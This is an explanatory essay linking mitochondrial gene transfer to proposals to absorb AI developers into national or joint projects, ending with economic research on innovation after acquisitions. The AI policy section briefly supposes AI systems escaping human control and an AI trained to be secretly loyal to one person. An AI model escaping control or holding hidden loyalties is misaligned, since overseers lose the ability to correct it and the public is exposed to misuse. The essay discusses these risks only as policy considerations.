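*Cytonuclear integration and coevolution* (Sloan, Warren and colleagues, 2018) describes three ways a gene can disappear from mitochondrial DNA: loss, transfer and functional replacement. Many genes were lost, probably because the host already had genes for the same purpose. Others moved to the nucleus, including *atp1*, which encodes part of the enzyme that makes ATP. Butenko and colleagues count at least 16 separate transfers of this gene in different lineages.

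In other cases, an unrelated gene in the nucleus took over the job. Jakobid mitochondria still have genes for a bacterial RNA polymerase, the enzyme that reads DNA. All other eukaryotes use a polymerase of a type found in viruses, made from a nuclear gene. Mitochondria also need to attach an iron-containing group to the protein cytochrome *c*. The ancestral machinery for this required several genes, four of which remain in the mitochondria of some species. Lineages have replaced this machinery at least 17 times with a single enzyme made from a nuclear gene.

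All three leave the same gap in mitochondrial DNA, so the number of missing genes is a poor measure of what the cell has lost. Human mitochondria contain more than 1,100 kinds of protein, and nuclear genes encode about 99% of them. Some of those genes descend from the bacterium, while others belonged to the host or arose later. By contrast, most of the genes missing from *Buchnera* have not moved to the aphid's chromosomes.

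A gene's fate may depend partly on how heavily the cell uses it. In a living alphaproteobacterium, genes whose counterparts eukaryotes have lost completely tend to have low activity. Genes whose counterparts were transferred to the nucleus are moderately active, and those with counterparts still in mitochondria are the most active. This fits the idea that cells could most easily do without the proteins they used least, though the bacterium is only a stand-in for an ancestor that lived more than 1.8 billion years ago.

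### How a gene moves to the nucleus

A successful transfer involves several steps:

1. A mitochondrion breaks down or fuses with another, and some of its DNA escapes and reaches the nucleus.
2. The DNA joins a chromosome in a place where it doesn't disrupt an essential gene.
3. The gene gains a promoter, so that the cell can read it.
4. The gene also gains a targeting signal, usually a short sequence at the start of the protein that directs it to the mitochondria. The signal can come from another nuclear gene.
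5. Ribosomes outside the mitochondrion make the protein, which passes through channels in the mitochondrion's two membranes. An enzyme inside cuts off the signal, and the protein folds and joins its partners.
6. The cell now has two working copies of the gene. If a mutation disables the one in the mitochondria, the nuclear copy can maintain the function, and deletions may later remove what is left of the original.

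Mitochondrial DNA reaches the nucleus often enough for researchers to see new cases within a few human generations. Transfers that produce a working gene are much rarer, partly because the two genomes can use different genetic codes. In human mitochondria, the DNA letters TGA specify an amino acid, but in the nucleus they mark the end of a protein. Most human mitochondrial genes would therefore produce a shortened protein if they moved to the nucleus unchanged.

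Some proteins may be easier to redirect to mitochondria than others. Using prediction software, Butenko and colleagues found that several ribosomal proteins still made inside mitochondria already contain sequences resembling targeting signals. Many ribosomal proteins that single-celled eukaryotes make from nuclear genes reach the mitochondria without a recognisable signal.

Researchers have also tried to move mitochondrial genes to the nucleus. In human cells with a defective mitochondrial gene, nuclear versions of *atp6* and *atp8* have sometimes restored function, but attempts with six other genes failed. In yeast, transfers of *atp8* and *rps3* worked, as did transfers of *cox2* and *atp9* after researchers altered the proteins. All the rescued yeast strains still had some defects. Natural transfers may therefore also cause defects at first, although evolution has had far more time to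 find versions that work well.

### Why transferred genes spread

*Cellular and environmental dynamics influence species-specific extents of organelle gene retention* lists several advantages of moving a gene to the nucleus. The gene can avoid some of the chemical damage and copying errors that affect mitochondrial DNA, and it can recombine during sexual reproduction, which prevents Muller's ratchet. The move may also save energy, because a cell can contain hundreds or thousands of copies of its mitochondrial DNA but usually has only one nucleus.

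Butenko and colleagues doubt that protection from mutation explains how gene transfers to the nucleus begin. An individual with the gene in its nucleus is no healthier than others at first, and the benefit appears only when mutations damage the mitochondrial gene in other lineages. Veeraragavan and colleagues accept that the individual gains nothing directly, but argue that populations can still evolve towards transfer.

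A rough calculation shows that even a small initial disadvantage can outweigh the benefit of moving a gene to the nucleus. Suppose mutations disable a mitochondrial gene in one line of descent in 100,000 per generation and hardly ever disable the nuclear copy. Avoiding these mutations then gives an advantage of about 0.00001, which selection can act on only if the effective population size is above roughly 100,000. If the nuclear copy works slightly less well and reduces its carriers' offspring by one in 1,000, the disadvantage is 100 times the benefit. Such a transfer will usually spread only by chance, in a population with an effective size of about 1,000 or less.

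Butenko and colleagues propose that many transfers happened this way. In a small population with a high mitochondrial mutation rate, mutations keep disabling the original genes, and individuals with only the nuclear copies can replace the rest by chance. Several genes may move in quick succession. If the population later grows, selection can improve the nuclear versions. The conditions that let harmful mutations accumulate in *Buchnera* may therefore have helped move mitochondrial genes to the nucleus, where recombination could protect them.

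This would explain why most major groups of eukaryotes have kept similar sets of mitochondrial genes for very long periods, while a few lineages lost many genes in what look like bursts. But those losses may have been gradual, if species with intermediate numbers of genes died out or haven't been found. The proposal is also hard to test, because living species may have different mutation rates and population sizes from the species in which the transfers happened.

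### Why some genes stay

One widely discussed explanation for why mitochondria still have some genes is that the proteins these genes encode are hard to import. Many of the proteins are hydrophobic (they repel water) and work within the mitochondrion's inner membrane. When human cells make them outside the mitochondria, most go by mistake to another membrane system, the endoplasmic reticulum, but Atp8, which is less hydrophobic, does not. Researchers have got some of the other proteins into mitochondria by making them less hydrophobic, which is good evidence that hydrophobicity hinders import. But some of the remaining genes encode proteins that are not very hydrophobic.

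Another explanation, called co-location for redox regulation, is that mitochondria kept the genes they need to control how they release energy. They release it by passing electrons along a chain of proteins, and a blockage can produce harmful chemicals. A mitochondrion that has the genes for the chain's main proteins can quickly make more of whichever one is in short supply. A gene in the nucleus cannot easily respond to the needs of one mitochondrion among hundreds.

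*Why a Chloroplast Needs Its Own Genome Tethered to the Thylakoid Membrane* defends this view with evidence from chloroplasts, the organelles where plants carry out photosynthesis. Chloroplasts descend from a different bacterium but have also kept genes for proteins that move electrons. Butenko and colleagues find the overall pattern compatible with this explanation, since every known mitochondrion that uses oxygen appears to have kept some DNA. However, researchers have not found a control system of this kind that most eukaryotes share. The explanation has also become so flexible that little could refute it except an oxygen-using mitochondrion without DNA.

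Mitochondria that make any of their own proteins need ribosomes, which may explain why they all keep genes for ribosomal RNA. *Massively Convergent Evolution for Ribosomal Protein Gene Content* finds that mitochondria and chloroplasts have also tended to keep genes for the same core ribosomal proteins.

Johnston and Williams compared the explanations statistically in *Evolutionary inference across eukaryotes identifies specific pressures favoring mitochondrial gene retention* (2016). They recorded which of 65 protein-coding genes were present in the mitochondrial DNA of 2,015 species. These species had only 74 of the roughly 37 billion billion possible combinations. Shared ancestry explains much of this similarity, so Johnston and Williams used a family tree to identify separate losses and estimate the order in which genes tend to disappear.

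They then tested which properties of a gene predicted that order. Genes tended to stay if their proteins were hydrophobic or had a central position in a larger group of proteins. So did genes whose DNA contained more of the letters G and C, which bind to each other more strongly than A and T do. The hydrophobicity result supports the import explanation, and the result for central position fits the idea of local control. The role of G and C is less clear, though they may make a gene more stable. The model also predicted which artificial transfers had succeeded.

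Giannakis, Arrowsmith and colleagues repeated the test in *Evolutionary inference across eukaryotes identifies universal features shaping organelle gene retention* (2022), with 10,328 mitochondrial genomes and 5,176 from plastids, the group of organelles that includes chloroplasts. They fitted a model based on hydrophobicity and G and C content to half of the genes and used it to predict how readily lineages lose the others. The correlation between predicted and actual ranks was 0.63 for mitochondria and 0.60 for plastids.

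A model fitted only to plastid genes predicted the mitochondrial ranks just as well, with a correlation of 0.65. This is strong evidence that similar pressures act on both organelles, because the two lost genes separately. Johnston (2024), in *The Nitroplast and Its Relatives Support a Universal Model*, extended the comparison to several endosymbionts and the nitroplast, a recently recognised organelle descended from another bacterium. Still, a correlation of 0.63 accounts for only about 40% of the variation in ranks.

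These properties also cannot explain why one species keeps more genes than another. Veeraragavan and colleagues report that parasites tend to have fewer mitochondrial genes and organisms in changeable environments tend to have more, which is consistent with the idea that local control is most useful when energy demand varies. But there are exceptions, such as the parasite *Blastocystis*, whose mitochondria have more genes than those of animals.

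### Repair with imported enzymes

Human mitochondria make 13 of their own proteins, none of which repairs DNA, so all their repair enzymes come from nuclear genes. One of these imported enzymes, DNA polymerase gamma, copies mitochondrial DNA and corrects many of its own errors. Others replace single damaged bases. But human mitochondria lack nucleotide excision repair, which the nucleus uses to cut out damage from ultraviolet light. *Buchnera* has also lost its genes for this type of repair.

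Mitochondria can partly make up for missing repair pathways because each cell has many copies of their DNA. Experiments with human cell lines suggest that cells break down some damaged copies instead of repairing them, and undamaged copies can then take their place. Cells can also digest whole mitochondria that work badly.

The host's control of repair has an evolutionary advantage. When *Buchnera* loses a repair gene, its descendants can almost never regain it. But if a mutation damages a repair gene in an animal's nucleus, sexual reproduction can still produce offspring with a working copy, and selection can favour them.

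Even so, host control does not guarantee good repair. Vertebrate mitochondrial DNA often mutates about 20 times as fast as nuclear DNA. In most plants, and in some corals and sponges, mitochondrial DNA mutates more slowly than nuclear DNA. Recombination between copies of mitochondrial DNA helps plants repair damage, and it may do the same in corals. The mitochondrial DNA of soft corals and their relatives has gained a gene, *msh1*, which may support such repair and probably arrived with a virus. Among the plants that Veeraragavan and colleagues list, the fastest mitochondrial mutation rate is about 5,000 times the slowest.

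### Harmful mutations and selection in the female germ line

Animal mitochondria usually pass only from mother to offspring and seldom recombine, so they should be vulnerable to Muller's ratchet. In 1996 Michael Lynch looked for signs of damage in transfer RNAs. Animals make one set of these molecules from mitochondrial genes and another from nuclear genes, so he could compare RNAs that do the same job in the same organism. The mitochondrial genes had evolved faster, and their RNAs folded into less stable shapes.

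The comparison suggests that mildly harmful mutations have become fixed, but does not prove it, because mitochondrial ribosomes make only a few proteins and may tolerate less stable transfer RNAs. Nuclear genes may also have evolved to compensate. Lambert and Moran later ran a similar test on ribosomal RNA in insect symbionts.

Bennett and Moran report that most harmful mutations in organelle DNA are recent, remain rare and do not become fixed. They attribute this, at least in animals, to strong selection in the female germ line, the cells that give rise to eggs.

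Two mouse studies from 2008 support them. Fan and colleagues introduced mitochondrial DNA with two harmful mutations into the germ line of female mice. The more severe mutation disappeared within four generations. The milder one persisted through many generations, although the mice that inherited it developed heart and muscle disease.

Stewart and colleagues studied a much wider range of mutations. They began with mice whose DNA polymerase gamma could not correct its errors, so their mitochondria acquired random mutations. They then bred female descendants with a normal polymerase that had inherited the mutated mitochondrial DNA, and sequenced that DNA in later generations. Mutations that changed proteins had quickly become rarer than expected from the number of silent mutations, which indicates that selection had removed many of them.

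A bottleneck probably helps this selection. A mouse egg has about 200,000 copies of mitochondrial DNA. The number per cell falls to perhaps hundreds or thousands early in development, then rises again as new eggs form. Suppose 30% of a female's copies have a harmful mutation. If each germ cell receives 200 copies at random, about 95% of the cells will have between 24% and 36% mutant copies. If each receives 200,000, nearly all will have very close to 30%. The smaller number makes the cells differ more, so selection can act against those with the most mutant copies.

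The same thing happens when an aphid passes few *Buchnera* to each embryo. But mice can remove defective mitochondria before an offspring develops, so selection may do them little harm. Researchers are still unsure how much of this selection acts on individual mitochondria and how much on whole cells.

The experiment by Fan and colleagues also shows the limits of this screening. A cell can often work normally until a large share of its mitochondrial DNA is defective, so mildly harmful mutations can escape selection. These mutations are also the most likely to accumulate through the ratchet. Germ-line selection may therefore prevent rapid failure but not the slow damage that Lynch found in transfer RNAs.

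### Why organelles escaped the worst decay

Bennett and Moran expect old insect symbionts to become a burden to their hosts, and they ask why mitochondria have not become as great a burden. Besides germ-line selection, they cite the small number of mitochondrial genes left to damage and the host's control of mitochondrial replication, which they consider the most important factor. The table compares *Buchnera* with animal mitochondria.

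| | *Buchnera* | Animal mitochondria |
|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding genes | Several hundred | Usually 13 |
| Genes for copying its DNA | Mostly in the bacterium | In the host's nucleus |
| Proteins imported from the host | At least one known | More than 1,100 kinds in humans |
| Selection before transmission to offspring | Possible, but not demonstrated | Demonstrated in several animals, including mice and flies |

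A mutation in a replication gene can help a symbiont multiply at the host's expense. The insect symbionts with the most reduced genomes have mostly kept genes for replicating themselves and making proteins, while mitochondria have mostly kept genes for producing energy. A mutation in one of these energy genes is likely to harm the host cell, so selection among hosts can remove it. Zachar and Boza similarly describe the transfer of genes to the nucleus as central control that limits competition among symbionts.

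Host control has not eliminated that competition. Some mitochondrial DNA in worms and flies spreads within its host despite being harmful. Mitochondria no longer have genes for the enzymes that copy their DNA, but differences in the DNA can still affect how often those enzymes copy it.

Having few genes also helps, but is not enough by itself. Human mitochondrial DNA has about 16,600 base pairs, so at the same mutation rate per base pair it would acquire about one thirty-ninth as many mutations as the *Buchnera* genome of the pea aphid. But *Vidania* in planthoppers has continued to lose genes that its hosts once needed, even though its smallest genome has 68 protein-coding genes with known functions, almost the same as the 67 in *Reclinomonas* mitochondria. The number of remaining genes probably matters less than what they do and whether the host can supply the rest.

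Germ-line selection is the least general part of the explanation. Single-celled eukaryotes have no germ line, and mitochondria existed long before animals evolved one. In single-celled species, cells with failing mitochondria leave fewer descendants. Plants seem to rely more on recombination and low mutation rates.

The explanation as a whole is difficult to test because all known mitochondria descend from a single event. Early eukaryotes whose mitochondria decayed too far would have left no descendants, so the surviving lineages may make the arrangement look safer than it was. Plastids and the nitroplast provide a few more cases. Some insects, such as mealybugs, have also begun to support their symbionts with genes in their own chromosomes, which suggests that symbionts and organelles differ in degree.

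The bacterium's descendants lost all their independence in this arrangement. Mitochondria cannot copy or repair their DNA, or build most of their own parts, without the host. Zachar and Boza argue that the host probably also supplied the protein that exchanges the mitochondrion's ATP for its used form, ADP, which lets the rest of the cell use the energy. They consider dependence on imported proteins a sign that the partnership is becoming irreversible.

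Most hosts cannot live without mitochondria either, because their cells rely on them for energy. The proteins hosts make from nuclear genes also have to fit those made inside the mitochondria, and a mismatch can kill hybrids between species. But a change in conditions can make mitochondria unnecessary. At least one eukaryote that lives without oxygen appears to have lost them completely, while no mitochondrion is known to have returned to living on its own.

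## Proposals to bring AI developers into joint or national projects

Host cells took over the work of mitochondria gene by gene, and a consortium or national project could also take over an AI developer one function at a time. As of October 2026, the leading US developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were still private companies, and the US government had not merged them or taken charge of their research. But several writers and one official commission have proposed joint or national projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. Some of these proposals also include superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

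### Forms of integration

How far a developer has been absorbed depends on who controls its staff, its publications, its computing (the chips and data centres that train and run its models) and its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Control of the weights matters because anyone with a copy can run the model. The degree of absorption also depends on whether the company and its researchers can leave. The table lists five forms of integration, from loosest to tightest. Contracts and laws could change the details, and the last two rows describe arrangements that do not yet exist for the leading US developers.

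| Form | Staff | Computing | Model weights | Publication | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared standards and auditors | Company | Company | Company, with some access for auditors | Company, apart from agreed disclosures | A company can withdraw if the scheme is voluntary |
| State contracts and secure facilities | Company, with state vetting for secret work | Company or state, depending on the contract | Company, with state limits on secret models | State, for secret work | The company can leave when the contract ends |
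| Research consortium | Members lend staff to joint teams | Members pool some of it | Consortium, for joint models | Members decide together | A member can withdraw but may lose the joint models |
| Single national project | Project | Project | Project, at guarded sites | Project, mostly in secret | Hard for companies and restricted for key researchers |
| Full state ownership | Managers answerable to the state | State | State | State | The company leaves only if the state sells it |

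Owning part of a company does not always give a government control over it. The US government bought about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion in 2025 and received no board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A national project could give the government far more control over what AI developers do, even if they remained privately owned.

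A government could also gain control in small steps, a process some analysts call soft nationalization. It might first require companies to report large training runs, the computing jobs that produce new models. Later it could station inspectors inside the companies, require approval for the largest runs, and appoint directors or executives. These analysts doubt that the government would buy the companies outright, because Google and Microsoft are each worth over a trillion dollars, their AI research is closely tied to the rest of their business, and a takeover could slow the research. On this view, a developer could lose most of its independence even if no one decided to absorb it.

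Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalization has already begun, and counts subsidies, equity stakes, export controls and dependence on state contracts as signs of it. That definition is too broad for judging whether a developer has been absorbed, because a company that accepts a subsidy can still choose its own staff, keep its weights and turn down the next subsidy.

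### Ties between developers and governments in October 2026

On 29 September 2026, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, outside audits and security. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) describes it as the companies' commitment to police themselves. The companies keep their staff, computing and model weights under voluntary audits, so the accord does not absorb them.

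On 4 October Trump confirmed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as head of a new White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force. The task force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the role the federal government should play. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that it will not be a research laboratory. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* adds that the task force will review how the government learns of hacks and other incidents. It will then recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing legal powers.

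The government has also discussed taking stakes in the companies. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) cites a newspaper report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had floated a 5% government stake in each leading company. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was reportedly seeking by the autumn, a 5% stake would be worth about $70 billion but carry at most 5% of the votes. When an interviewer asked Trump about investing in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might". A source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration.

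Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes Altman as saying that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, though he thought this unlikely on the current course. He said this during a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense that had revived fears of nationalization in the industry.

In China, the state may already limit some AI researchers' freedom to leave, even at a private company. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) cites reports that the developer DeepSeek made certain employees hand in their passports because they knew trade secrets or even state secrets. Local officials reportedly told recruiters to stop approaching its staff.

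### The main proposals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the idea of a national project to a wide audience in 2024 with *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thinks the government is more likely to form a joint venture with AI developers and cloud computing companies, perhaps through defence contracts, than to seize the companies. The developers would agree to merge "more-or-less 'voluntarily'". A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, where they would face extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave.

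Aschenbrenner expects the companies to return to civilian products once the most dangerous period is over. His example is Boeing, which built bombers with the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner. But Boeing remained a separate company with its own engineers and factories while it built the bombers. Merged developers would first have to separate, and each would need enough staff, computing power and know-how to work alone.

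He presents the project mainly as a forecast. Critics reply that it also works as advocacy, because officials who believe a national race is inevitable are more likely to start one. It is too early to judge the prediction, but an accord on self-policing and a task force that writes reports are still far from what he describes.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an official body, made a similar-sounding proposal in November 2024. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. All 12 commissioners approved the report. They proposed multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a "DX rating" for AI supplies, which would put the project's orders ahead of others.

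The original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs under army control. The commission's version is looser, because its recommendation does not mention merging companies, taking their model weights or restricting their staff. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had largely left the method up to the executive branch.

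Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the company Gladstone AI went into more detail in their 2025 report. Over a year, they interviewed more than 100 people, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and builders of data centres. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists they interviewed thought the government would be bad at running such a project day to day. Harris and Harris therefore favour a public-private partnership, probably under the Department of Energy, with the developers supplying the technical expertise. The department would oversee the project as a whole and closely monitor its security, its control over the AI systems, and its chain of command.

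The partnership would also split the cost between the government and private investors. Harris and Harris cite a forecast that the largest data centre operators would spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of the US government's discretionary budget. They doubt that the government could pay for everything, so under their plan investors would keep funding more capable models in return for profits from the ones the project could sell securely. The government would pay for security, AI control and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund. Much of the evidence in their report comes from anonymous interviews, and the published version has long redactions, so outsiders cannot check some of its most serious claims about the companies.

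Other proposals focus on ownership. In 2026, US senator Bernie Sanders called for the government to take 50% stakes in the big AI companies. Dolan's *Automatic for the people?* explains that a public fund would hold the shares, give citizens a say in the technology and direct some of the profits to the workers most affected by it. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that it should not be in the hands of oligarchs. Aschenbrenner makes a similar comparison but would keep the companies private.

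An international project would divide control among several governments. Some advocates call for a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory funded by many countries. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a plain-English draft treaty for one. Its author tentatively considers an international project feasible and desirable, but describes the note as closer to work in progress than a finished study.

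Aschenbrenner would begin with a tighter alliance of democracies, modelled on the secret wartime agreement in which Britain and the United States pooled their work on nuclear weapons. Other countries could share the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. For researchers, the alliance would be very different from CERN, which publishes its results openly.

### Security against theft

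Advocates of a national project base much of their case on the risk of theft. If a spy copies a model's weights, a rival country gets the model without paying to train it. Aschenbrenner and the Harrises think private companies could not withstand a determined effort by Chinese intelligence to steal them. The Harrises add that teams studying existing data centres have so far concluded that nobody can upgrade them to the necessary standard. The Harrises recommend new sites far from cities, with vetted staff.

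They also argue that the project would have to protect its buildings as well as its weights. If saboteurs destroyed the secure data centre during a race with China, the project would have to stop work or move to a less secure site, where the weights would be easier to steal.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, questions whether merging the developers would reduce theft. It accepts that a single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them. But the project would also be a more valuable target, so serious attacks might come sooner, before its defences were ready. The government could instead provide strong security to several companies or require them to pay for it themselves.

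Harris and Harris also want much better security at the existing companies, even if there is no national project. The risk of theft is therefore a good argument for state help with security. It justifies a merger only if the government could protect one project well but not three or four.

### Racing between companies and between states

Companies that compete to build AGI first may neglect safety to save time. A single project would remove that pressure between Western developers and could bring their safety researchers together. It would also reduce the number of teams that could make a catastrophic mistake. If each of five projects independently had a 5% chance of building an AI system that escaped human control, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 23%. Merging them would reduce this to 5%, but only if the merged project were as careful as each of the five. If it moved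 faster or had fewer outside critics, the risk could be much higher.

Forethought also expects a single project to lose some of the benefits of competition. Rival companies have a reason to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Regulation could limit the most harmful competition, and teams inside a single project might still race each other.

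The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling Western computing could speed up the US project and extend its lead, which it could later use to pause for safety work. If the United States is 12 months ahead and pooling saves it another six, its lead grows to 18 months. But if China responds by merging its own developers and also saves six months, the lead returns to 12, and if bureaucracy then delays the US project by three months, the lead falls to nine.

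Harris and Harris argue that a project of this size would use too much energy to hide from China. They expect China to respond by accelerating its own work and trying to disrupt the American project, perhaps by delaying exports of data centre components. They do not consider this a decisive objection, because China is already spying on the companies and investing heavily, and would react the same way to a private company close to superintelligence. They also propose that the United States delay Chinese progress, which they admit could cause escalation.

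A larger lead would help only if the US government were willing to use it. Forethought points out that a government that had justified the project as a race against China might find it politically difficult to pause.

### Power, secrecy and public control

Aschenbrenner argues for public control because superintelligence would give its owner military power. He would rather see that power under courts, laws and an elected government, which have checked the military for centuries, than under company executives. He also argues that companies' own attempts at special governance collapsed the first time they were tested.

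Forethought shares this concern about power but draws the opposite conclusion. When there are several developers, each has rivals with the expertise and motive to expose misconduct, such as training an AI system to be secretly loyal to one person. A single project would have no Western rivals and would work more closely with the president, making it easier for a small group to seize lasting control. The public might also get worse access to advanced AI, because the project would not need to sell its best models to stay ahead of competitors.

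One possible safeguard is to limit the project to training and testing the basic models, then sharing slightly less advanced versions with many companies, which would adapt and sell them. Forethought thinks this would help but would be easy to reverse. A government project would share its models only as long as the policy lasted because, unlike a company in a competitive market, it would not need to sell them to survive.

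The Harrises also worry about concentrated power, though they are more favourable to a national project. Strong security requires limiting access to a few people, which makes it easier for those few to misuse the technology. They propose checks like those on nuclear weapons, requiring several people to approve major decisions, and want them in place before the project has any dangerous technology.

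Secrecy is already a problem without a national project. People in companies and government told the Harrises that some developers use policy teams and senior managers to filter what officials learn. In a joint project, officials could talk directly to the researchers, and the Harrises recommend protection for whistleblowers. That would keep the government better informed, but the public and independent scientists would probably learn less than they do now.

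Forethought tentatively concludes that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but considers the question very uncertain. The conclusion depends partly on how likely one thinks AI is to escape human control. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from this cause below 10%, lower than many others do. Someone who thought the risk much higher, and expected a single project to reduce it, could accept Forethought's other arguments and still favour the merger. Forethought also thinks that how well a project is designed matters more than how many projects there are.

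### Whether a single project is inevitable

Some advocates argue that a merger will happen anyway, so it is better to plan for one early. They say, for example, that training the most advanced models may become too expensive for more than one developer. Forethought replies that this depends on revenue as well as cost. If training costs each developer $100 billion and the market is worth $250 billion, two developers that split the market equally each take in $125 billion and cover their costs. If the market is worth only $150 billion, each takes in $75 billion and loses money, and one of them will probably withdraw or merge.

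Another argument is that the first developer to automate AI research could improve its models so quickly that nobody would catch up. A government could prevent this without merging the companies. For example, it could make the leader sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing used for its best model, so the rivals would never fall too far behind.

National security concerns will almost certainly draw governments further into AI development, but governments can get much of what they want through contracts and partnerships. Two developers doing the same work spend more than one would, though Forethought argues that the extra spending can be worthwhile if competition between them produces enough new ideas.

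## What happens to research capacity in absorbed firms and consortia

AI companies that joined a national project could return to civilian work later only if they could still work alone. No AI developer has been through such a project, but economists have studied what happens to research after corporate acquisitions and in a consortium that rival chipmakers formed in 1987.

An organisation that hands over part of its work may lose capacity, become dependent on its partner, or both. A company that closes its chemistry laboratory and buys the same results from a partner has become dependent, even if the chemistry is now better. A research team can also lose capacity without becoming dependent, for example if it stops having good ideas after a takeover but could still leave at any time. Whether either could later recover is a separate question.

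### Inventors after a takeover

Kapoor and Lim (2007), in *The impact of acquisitions on the productivity of inventors at semiconductor firms*, compared inventors at acquired firms with those at independent firms and at the acquiring firms. Inventors at acquired firms were less productive than those at independent firms, and their productivity converged with that of the acquirers' own inventors. They were more productive if the two firms worked in similar ways, if the firms' skills overlapped moderately, and if the acquired firm was relatively large.

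Kapoor and Lim attribute the lower productivity to weaker incentives. For example, a good invention that can make an engineer rich at a start-up may earn a bonus at a large company. According to INSEAD Knowledge, Kapoor took up the subject after noticing that promising start-ups' technology seemed to stall once another company bought them.

The stalling could also have happened without the takeover. A start-up often attracts a buyer just after its big idea has worked, and its next few years might have been less inventive anyway. Comparing acquired firms with firms nobody bought cannot rule this out.

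Seru (2014) dealt with this problem in *Firm Boundaries Matter* by comparing takeover targets whose friendly mergers went through with targets whose friendly mergers collapsed for reasons unrelated to their research, such as the stock market crash of 1987. Seru read news articles about each failed deal to check why it collapsed. Since buyers had chosen all of these firms, any weakness that attracts buyers should be equally common in both groups.

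Seru measured the amount of research by the number of patents, and its novelty by how often later patents cited them. He then compared the change at acquired firms with the change at firms that stayed independent. Suppose patents from both groups average ten citations before the deals, and afterwards those from the independent firms average nine and those from the acquired firms three. The acquired firms' average fell by seven, but it would probably have fallen by one anyway, so the estimated effect of the merger is a loss of six citations per patent, or 60%. Seru found a decline of about that size. *Firm Boundaries Matter* also reports that the acquired firms produced fewer innovations.

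The decline came from diversifying mergers, in which the target joined a conglomerate, a company with several different businesses. Targets in other mergers showed no such decline, so a change of owner does not by itself damage research. The decline was larger if the conglomerate already had an active internal capital market, in which headquarters moved money between divisions.

Seru's explanation is that researchers know more than headquarters about how promising a new project is. If they may lose their budget to another division, they have a reason to exaggerate its promise. Senior managers know this, so they become reluctant to fund unusual projects. Conglomerates with more novel research tend to let divisions control their own research budgets, which fits this explanation.

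Most of the loss came from inventors who stayed at the acquired firms, rather than from the best inventors leaving. People left acquired and independent firms at similar rates, but the impact of an average inventor's work at the acquired firms fell by more than half.

Patents don't record everything researchers do. *The Impact of Acquisitions in the Biotechnology Sector on R&D Productivity* (2022) mentions that former inventors may move to roles that don't involve patents, so their skills may be intact and in use elsewhere in the company. The same paper notes that most earlier studies found a loss of productivity after mergers, so the direction of Seru's result is not unusual.

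Koh, Wang and You (2020) also compared completed mergers with withdrawn ones and found that targets became less innovative, but research productivity rose at the buyers and in the combined firms. In their data, conglomerates spent less on research than single-business firms but were more productive at innovation, especially when their divisions used related technologies or a senior executive coordinated the work.

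These findings are compatible with Seru's. If a buyer moves ten engineers from a risky project to its main product, the engineers may produce fewer original patents while the company as a whole does better. Bena, in *Ideas, Inventors, and Deals*, a review of research on mergers and innovation, adds that outcomes vary because buyers and targets do not pair up at random. An average over many mergers is therefore a poor guide to any particular one, especially one that a government arranges.

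### When integration does most harm

A buyer could protect an acquired team by leaving it alone, but that would make it harder to combine the two firms' technologies. Puranam, Singh and Zollo (2006), in *Organizing for innovation*, call this the coordination-autonomy dilemma. They found that integrating an acquired firm into the buyer's structure made new products less likely immediately after the deal. The harm was greater for firms that had not yet launched a product, but these effects disappeared as the firms' work matured.

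A more optimistic summary from Penn State reports that immediate integration improves innovation in the longer term. It advises against integrating gradually or while a team is doing its most exploratory work.

This evidence is weaker than Seru's on cause and effect, because buyers decide which firms to integrate. They may absorb a team whose products are already late and leave a successful one alone. The timing is still plausible, because a team with no product yet depends heavily on informal cooperation among a few people, which a reorganisation can easily disrupt.

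Puranam, Singh and Chaudhuri (2009) accept that integration can destroy the abilities that made a firm worth buying, but argue that the two firms may still need to integrate to coordinate their work.

### Why a firm needs its own research

A company that hands research to a partner may also become worse at judging the partner's work. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define "absorptive capacity" as a firm's ability to recognise valuable outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. In one experiment they cite, students who had learned the programming language Pascal found it much easier to learn LISP than students who had never programmed.

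On this view, research gives a firm new results and also helps it use other people's. A simplified version of the argument is

*K* = *R* + *γE*

Here *K* is the useful knowledge a firm gains in a year, *R* is what it discovers itself, *E* is the relevant knowledge available outside the firm, and *γ* is the share of that outside knowledge it can absorb. The important assumption is that *γ* rises with *R*. Suppose *R* is 10, *E* is 100 and *γ* is 0.5, so the firm gains 60. If it then cuts its own research so that *R* falls to 2, and *γ* stays the same, it still gains 52, and the cut might look worthwhile. But if *γ* falls to 0.1, it gains only 12.

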